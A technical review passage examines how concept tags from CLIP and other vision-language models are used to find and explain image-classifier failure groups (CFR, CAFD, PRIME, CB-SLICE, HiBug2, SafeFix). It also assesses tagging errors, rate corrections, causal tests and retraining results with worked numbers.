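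Errors in counting and negation matter less for the CFR, whose concepts are mostly single objects and attributes, than for methods that use whole phrases. If a tagger ignores the word "without" in "a dog without a collar", it will collect images of dogs with collars, and the failure rate will be for the opposite concept.

A wrong tag can still help predict failures. If CLIP tags most husky pictures "sled" and the classifier often fails on huskies, a high CFR for "sled" is a valid warning about the next picture with that tag. Debole and colleagues found a related effect on Shapes3d, where one model built on CLIP's concept scores detected red pill-shaped objects with an F1 score of 0.96, even though CLIP's labels mostly disagreed with the true ones. CAFD's success in finding failures is therefore weak evidence that its tags are correct. A developer who responds to the high CFR for "sled" by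 collecting pictures of sleds could be wasting the effort.

### Does the aligner go wrong on failures?

The aligner's tags for a new image may reflect the classifier's own mistake. For example, if the classifier represents a husky much like a wolf, the husky would get wolf-like tags, and CAFD would look up the CFRs of the wrong concepts.

This is an inference. The closest evidence, from Hu and colleagues, is about class names, not whole lists of concepts such as "snow" and "collar".

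Abbasishahkoo and colleagues treat their aligners' R-squared values as grounds for trusting the tags. But these values average over all images, most of which the classifier gets right, so an aligner can fit well overall and still fit poorly on the images the classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, the aligner leaves 17% of the variation unexplained. If 5% of the images were failures and the aligner left 50% unexplained on those, leaving about 15% unexplained on the rest would produce the same average.

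The aligner may also be unable to recover some concepts from any image. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* that a concept's score is unreliable if the classifier's representation doesn't contain the concept, which may happen when the concept is irrelevant to the task. For example, a network trained only to tell dogs from wolves may not encode the colour of a collar. For each concept, they measure how well a linear function of the representation can reproduce CLIP's scores. Where the fit is poor, they shrink the score and widen its margin of error. A developer could use the same measure to drop concepts that the aligner can't recover, though it wouldn't show whether the aligner mis-tags the remaining concepts on images the classifier gets wrong.

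A developer could detect that by comparing the aligner's tags with CLIP's, separately for failures and correct predictions. It may be simpler to skip the aligner, since running CLIP on ImageNet's test images would add only 36 seconds to CAFD's 840.

### Correcting the rates

If a person checks a sample of tagged and untagged images, the formulas above can be solved for the true rate. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive this correction for tag errors that are unrelated to failure:

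$$r_1=\frac{q\,f_T-(1-p)\,f_U}{p+q-1}$$

For the sleds, the correction turns the observed 17% back into 40%. But the denominator is only 0.24, so any error in the observed gap becomes about four times as large. The precision is also uncertain. If a person checks 100 images tagged "sled" and finds a sled in 25, the 95% interval for the precision is 18% to 34%. The corrected failure rate is 52% at the low end of that interval and 31% at the high end. When the tagger is no better than chance, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. Gannamaneni and colleagues use the denominator to flag attributes whose corrected rates are untrustworthy.

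The correction leaves the rate at 25% for the tagger that missed half of the failing sled pictures, because that tagger's precision is 100%. Gannamaneni and colleagues also give a full version with extra terms for tagging errors that depend on whether the classifier fails. Estimating those terms takes a lot of human work, especially for combinations of attributes, so their search for weak spots uses the simpler version.

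An audit can measure the dependence if it samples failures and correct predictions separately. Suppose the 200 sled pictures are part of the same set of 10,000 images. The untagged images then include 1,020 failures, 40 of which show a sled. A person who checks 200 of these failures will find about eight sleds, which gives an estimate of 41 missed sled pictures, close to the actual 40.

The 8,820 untagged images that the classifier got right are harder to check. None of them shows a sled, but a person who found none in a sample of 200 still couldn't rule out a share of 1.9%, or 166 images. The true failure rate could then be as low as 22%. A person would have to check about 1,900 correctly classified images to raise that lower limit to 37%. A developer could save time by starting with images where the concept just missed the top ten, but would then miss sleds that CLIP ranked much lower.

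A developer could weight each image by the probability that it shows the concept. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) describes this kind of estimator for cases where a model guesses people's race or ethnicity from their names and addresses. An image with a 30% chance of showing a sled would count as 0.3 of a sled picture, whether or not the classifier fails on it. This accounts for uncertainty in the tags but doesn't undo the dilution. If each tagged image in the first example has a weight of 0.246 and each untagged one a weight of 0.004, the weighted failure rate is 16%, slightly further from the true 40% than the unweighted 17%. Weighting works better when the probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. CLIP's similarity scores aren't probabilities, so the developer would have to convert them using labelled examples.

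Requiring two taggers to agree removes many false alarms. If each tagger finds 80% of the sleds and wrongly tags 5% of the other images, and their errors are independent, 84% of the images they both tag are sleds. The observed failure rate rises from 17% with one tagger to 35% with both. But requiring agreement lowers the observed rate when taggers tend to miss the images the classifier gets wrong. If each tagger independently misses half of the failing sled pictures and none of the rest, only 20 of the 80 failures get both tags, and the observed rate falls from 25% to 14%. Accepting a tag from either tagger would raise it to 33%, but would also let in more false alarms. The right rule depends on which kind of error is more common, so the tags have to be audited before choosing one.

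A few hundred expert labels can also improve the tagger itself. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues kept CLIP's image embeddings but replaced text matching with a Gaussian process fitted to 340 images with expert concept labels. This statistical method predicts a new image's concepts from labelled images with similar embeddings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The chance that an image with a concept scored higher than one without it rose from 66% to 92% for birds, from 66% to 82% for faces and from 57% to 88% for skin lesions. CLIP's embeddings evidently contain much more information about these concepts than text matching can extract. The method's probabilities were also close to the true frequencies, which the weighted estimator requires.

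This approach suits a short list of concepts better than the thousands used for the CFR. Labelling 340 images for 5,000 concepts would take up to 1.7 million yes-or-no answers, and a concept that appears in 2% of images would have only about seven positive examples. A developer could use the CFR to pick a few dozen suspicious concepts and label images just for those. However, this would miss any concept whose rate looks average only because tag errors lowered it.

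Newer vision-language models should prevent much of this tagging error. The CFR relies on CLIP, and the LLaVA model in the 2025 audit was a small one, which Debole and colleagues chose partly for speed. Models have improved a great deal since then. A tagger that works well on blurry images and odd angles will also miss fewer concepts in the images that the classifier gets wrong. It is still worth testing a new tagger on the images at hand, because in the audit Grounding DINO was excellent on birds and close to guessing on faces. Some images also contain too little information for any tagger. In a 32-by-32-pixel photograph from CIFAR-10, a dog's collar may be two or three pixels wide.

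## Does the concept cause the failures, and does acting on it help?

If the tags were perfect, a high failure rate for "snow" would still show only that snow and failures tend to occur together. Even within one class, the animals may be farther from the camera when there is snow, or a pale dog may have little contrast with a white background. If distance causes the failures, collecting close-up pictures of dogs in the snow will do little good.

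Dogs in the snow may also be rare in the training set. Snow could still be causing the failures, since it may well mislead a classifier trained on few pictures of snowy dogs. A developer can test whether snow misleads the classifier in a given picture by editing the picture, but has to retrain the classifier to find out whether more snowy pictures would solve the problem.

### Changing only the snow

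The most direct way to test whether a concept causes failures is to change the concept and leave the rest of the image alone. Suppose a developer takes 100 photographs of dogs on grass and replaces the grass with snow. The classifier fails on 10 of the originals and 28 of the edited versions. Each dog has the same size and pose in both versions, so size and pose can't explain the 18 extra failures.

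Editing the pictures might also cause failures, for example by leaving odd edges around the dog. The developer should therefore also replace the grass with different grass. If the classifier fails on 16 of the pictures with new grass, editing accounts for 6 of the extra failures and snow for the other 12. Agarwal and colleagues did a similar experiment in which they gave objects new backgrounds. Contrast is harder to separate from snow, because snow changes the contrast around a pale dog, so the developer would have to try dogs of several colours.

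### PRIME's test on generated images

Rezaei and colleagues tested PRIME's findings on newly generated images. They left out Living17's butterfly and dog classes because the classifier almost never failed on them. For each remaining class, they picked two failure modes that shared no images and two combinations of tags whose images the classifier always labeled correctly. ChatGPT turned each set of tags into a caption, and an image generator produced 50 images per caption.

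The classifier was less accurate on pictures of hard groups than on those of easy groups, which Rezaei and colleagues take as further support for PRIME. An accuracy of 50% measured on 50 pictures has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the results for a single caption are rough.

The test shows that a description can be enough to produce difficult pictures, so the weakness isn't limited to a few odd photographs in the dataset. But the test can't show which part of the description matters, because bear captions such as "a photo of a gray bear in water" and "a photo of a black bear cub on a tree branch" differ in colour, age and setting.

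The generator may also add things that the caption doesn't mention. Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned it on Living17 to make its pictures resemble the classifier's training data. If apes on branches are usually far from the camera in Living17, they will probably be far away in the generated pictures too. A caption can also change the meaning of a tag. For apes, the tag "sky" became "a photo of an ape in the sky", which almost certainly doesn't describe the original photographs.

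### Switching a concept inside the classifier

A concept bottleneck model allows a cleaner experiment because a developer can change one predicted concept while the others stay the same. The model's concept encoder gives each concept a probability, and its label predictor then chooses the class from the concepts alone. Developers train the two parts one at a time or together, using images with both class and concept labels.

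CB-SLICE (Konforti et al., ICML 2026) uses such models to find and explain groups of failures. Its model for Waterbirds has 112 concepts for the bird and four for the background. The label predictor receives each concept as a yes or no, because exact probabilities could carry extra information about the image, and the concepts would then no longer fully explain the prediction.

To measure the influence of concept $i$ on one image, they set it to absent and then to present, and compare the resulting class probabilities with the original ones:

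$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the encoder's probability that the concept is present, $\hat y$ is the original class probabilities, and $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are the class probabilities after the change. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

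Suppose the encoder gives "lake" a probability of 0.9 and the label predictor gives "waterbird" 0.8. Setting "lake" to present changes nothing, because the label predictor's input already marks it as present. Setting it to absent lowers "waterbird" to 0.3, a divergence of 0.58. The score multiplies this divergence by the encoder's probability that "lake" is absent, so it is 0.1 × 0.58, or about 0.06. If the encoder had given "lake" only 0.6, the score would be 0.4 × 0.58, or about 0.23.

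The score is therefore lower when the encoder is more confident, even if it is wrong. A concept that the encoder predicts confidently but wrongly could rank low even though correcting it would fix the final prediction.

Switching a concept shows how it affects the second part of the model, but not why the encoder predicted it. Konforti and colleagues describe a group of landbirds that the model took for waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, so this mistake pushes the prediction toward "waterbird". They argue that the background can't be the whole explanation, because the model still gets about 80% of landbirds on water right. But it gets over 99% right when they are on land, and the water may itself have led the encoder to misjudge the birds' size. Testing that would require changing the image.

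### How CB-SLICE groups the failures

Konforti and colleagues average the influence scores over the misclassified held-out images of each class and keep the ten most influential concepts per class. They then cluster the misclassified images by the encoder's raw scores for these concepts. They use a mixture model, as Domino does, but add two terms that favour clusters whose images have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts.

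To describe a cluster, the method switches each concept again and records how much the image's probability of belonging to the cluster changes. The concepts with the largest effect become the cluster's keywords. Each keyword shows whether the model predicted the concept as present or absent, and whether that prediction was right.

Knowing which part of the model failed helps a developer decide what to fix. In one experiment, the model had to add two handwritten digits. One cluster contained pairs of threes that the model added up to five because the encoder had read the right-hand three as a two. The encoder needs more varied examples of threes. Another cluster contained pairs of ones. The encoder read both digits correctly, but the label predictor gave the wrong sum. Konforti and colleagues had used red for 90% of the training images with two ones, and the failures were images that weren't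 red. The label predictor needs more examples of pairs of ones that aren't red.

A cluster that contains only failures doesn't show how often the model fails on similar images, so the problem Johnson and colleagues found with clusters applies here too. If "medium size" and "lake" describe a cluster of misclassified landbirds, a developer still has to check how often the model correctly classifies other landbirds with the same predicted concepts.

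### Results against Domino and HiBug2

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on datasets with two known weak slices each. These include blond men in CelebA, where the task was to predict a person's sex, and cats outdoors in MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. They matched each known slice with the discovered slice that fitted it best and used two measures. Precision@10 is the share of the ten most typical images in the discovered slice that belong to the known one. Matched ground-truth group frequency (MGF) is the same share for the whole discovered slice. These are the results for bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together:

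| Dataset | Domino: Precision@10 / MGF | HiBug2: Precision@10 / MGF | CB-SLICE: Precision@10 / MGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

CB-SLICE leads throughout, but part of the lead comes from clustering only failures. On Waterbirds, the accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report imply about 95 failures. About 38 are landbirds, 30 of them on water, and about 57 are waterbirds, 16 of them on land. Splitting these failures into just two slices, landbirds and waterbirds, would give an MGF of about 0.54, more than twice Domino's. CB-SLICE's 0.76 is still clearly better, but it divided the failures into ten slices, which average fewer than ten images each, and small slices make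 a high MGF easier to reach.

The comparison with HiBug2 is less informative. Konforti and colleagues gave HiBug2 the true concept labels, which should have helped, but had it search all classes together because slices within one class were too small for Precision@10. The known weak slices are defined by both class and setting, so a search that ignores class has no direct way to separate a weak slice such as waterbirds on land from landbirds on land.

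### Do outside tags explain the right model?

Konforti and colleagues object to methods that explain failures with a separate vision-language model. Such a model is disconnected from the classifier's reasoning, so it may give a plausible description that has nothing to do with the error, or introduce its own biases. For one group of misclassified women in CelebA, Domino's keywords included "man" and another method's included "native". The objection also applies to the CFR, since CLIP may tag an image "snow" even if the classifier doesn't use snow.

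The main reply is practical. Most deployed classifiers have no concept bottleneck, whereas a developer can use outside tags with any classifier. Konforti and colleagues point out that developers can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network, or train one just to study the data. But a separately trained bottleneck model is also disconnected from the deployed classifier, and the two can have quite different weak spots. These are the accuracies on three of the weak slices:

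| Weak slice | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, parts trained in turn | Bottleneck, parts trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Blond men | 95.6% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |

The ordinary network classifies nearly all the blond men correctly, so explaining why the bottleneck model fails on them would be of little use to the ordinary network's developer. Bottleneck models also need concept labels for training. For MetaShift, Konforti and colleagues got these labels from CLIP, so the explanations still depend on an outside tagger.

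### Collecting more pictures of weak spots

If a developer adds pictures of a weak concept and the classifier improves on new images with that concept, the diagnosis was useful even if the cause remains uncertain. The experiment needs a comparison, because extra training pictures of any kind tend to help. Chen and colleagues compared pictures from the slices where a model did worst with the same number chosen at random:

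| Task and measure (1 is perfect) | Before | Random pictures | Chosen with HiBug | Chosen with HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears, accuracy | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Estimating poses, average precision | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians, average precision | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

For bears, 500 random pictures produced almost two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining 2.2 percentage points amount to five or six images in a test set of 250. Chen and colleagues averaged five training runs, which reduces the influence of luck in training but not in the choice of test images. The evidence is stronger for the detector, whose score rose by 0.032 with the chosen pictures and hardly at all with random ones.

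Improving accuracy on one slice can lower it on others. In the teddy bear experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the classifier further on only the 20 pictures of white, sitting bears. Its accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%, but on slices with neither property it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%. They think the network overfitted to the new pictures. If the repaired slice made up 2% of all images, slices sharing one of its properties 30%, and slices with neither 68%, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.2 points.

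Keeping the original images in the training set should reduce this damage, and Chen and colleagues did so when they added the 500 bear pictures. A developer could also give the existing pictures of a weak concept more weight during training, which requires no new labels. But the extra weight probably has little effect if the classifier already gets most of those pictures right, as networks often do with training images.

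### Generating pictures for repair

*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits existing training photographs instead of collecting new ones. The method selects attribute values that are rare and have below-average accuracy, such as red hair in a classifier that predicts whether a person is wearing lipstick. An image generator changes the hair colour while following the outlines of the original photograph, and the new picture keeps the old label. A vision-language model then checks the attribute and the label, and 70–80% of the pictures pass.

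Xu and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of object from ImageNet, such as desks and purses. To a training set of 10,400 pictures, they added 100 that targeted pink objects and fabric textures. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.8% on pink objects, from 65.9% to 75.6% on fabric, and from 71.8% to 74.1% overall. Accuracy didn't change on pictures with rocks in the background, which they hadn't targeted. They conclude that the gains are concentrated on the weak spots.

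Most of the improvement seems to have been on images outside the two targeted groups, pink objects and fabric. The network got 59 more of the 2,600 validation images right overall, and the two groups can account for at most 17 of them. The percentages for pink objects are consistent with 72 correct answers out of 103 before and 77 after. Those for fabric are consistent with 27 out of 41 before and 31 after, or a small multiple of these numbers.

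Some of the improvement may be luck, since training the same network twice gives somewhat different results. This matters particularly for the weak spots. Xu and colleagues found them and measured the repair on the same validation images, so any weakness due to bad luck in the first run would tend to disappear on retraining, even without new pictures.

Still, the content of the new pictures seems to matter. Adding 100 pictures generated from the class name alone raised overall accuracy to 72.0%, while writing the prompts from HiBug's list of weak attributes raised it to 73.3%.

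Xu and colleagues also tested whether rarity alone is a good reason to add pictures. Red and yellow hair were both rare in the lipstick dataset, but CLIP, which they trained for the task, had below-average accuracy only on yellow hair. Adding pictures with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.1 percentage points, while adding pictures with red hair lowered accuracy on people with red hair by 0.8 points. This supports using failure rates to decide what to add, though the yellow-hair group was also more likely to improve by chance.

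### Selecting for variety instead

In the January 2026 paper that introduced the CFR's tagging procedure, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used concepts to choose images for retraining, but without any failure rates. Their method sorts unlabelled images by how unsure the classifier is, measured by the margin between its two highest class probabilities. The least certain images fill the first tenth of the labelling budget. The method then goes down the list and accepts an image only if it increases the variety of the tags selected so far, measured as

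$$\text{diversity}=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is concept $c$'s share of all those tags. For simplicity, suppose each image has one tag and the selection contains eight images of snow, one of grass and one of sand. Its diversity is 0.92. Another image of sand would raise it to 1.10, while another image of snow would lower it to 0.87. The method would reject the snow image even if the classifier failed on most images with snow.

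Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report the results as a share of the improvement they got by labelling every candidate image and retraining on all of them. On ImageNet, their method achieved 38% of that improvement on average, 5.7 percentage points more than the next-best method. Because this lead is a share of the improvement, it would equal about 0.2 points of accuracy if labelling everything raised accuracy by 4 points.

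Selecting images for both variety and uncertainty worked much better than using either criterion alone. With the largest ImageNet budget, the combined method achieved 62% of the possible improvement, compared with 25% for selecting by uncertainty alone and 27% for starting from random images and then selecting for variety. Uncertain images are often similar to one another, so labelling more of them may not improve the classifier much. A developer who used the whole budget on the concept with the highest failure rate could have the same problem.

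Using more images didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the share of the possible improvement achieved fell from 86% to 82% when the number of images rose from 10% to 15% of the test set. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute such drops to forgetting, in which a network trained on new images starts to misclassify some it used to get right.
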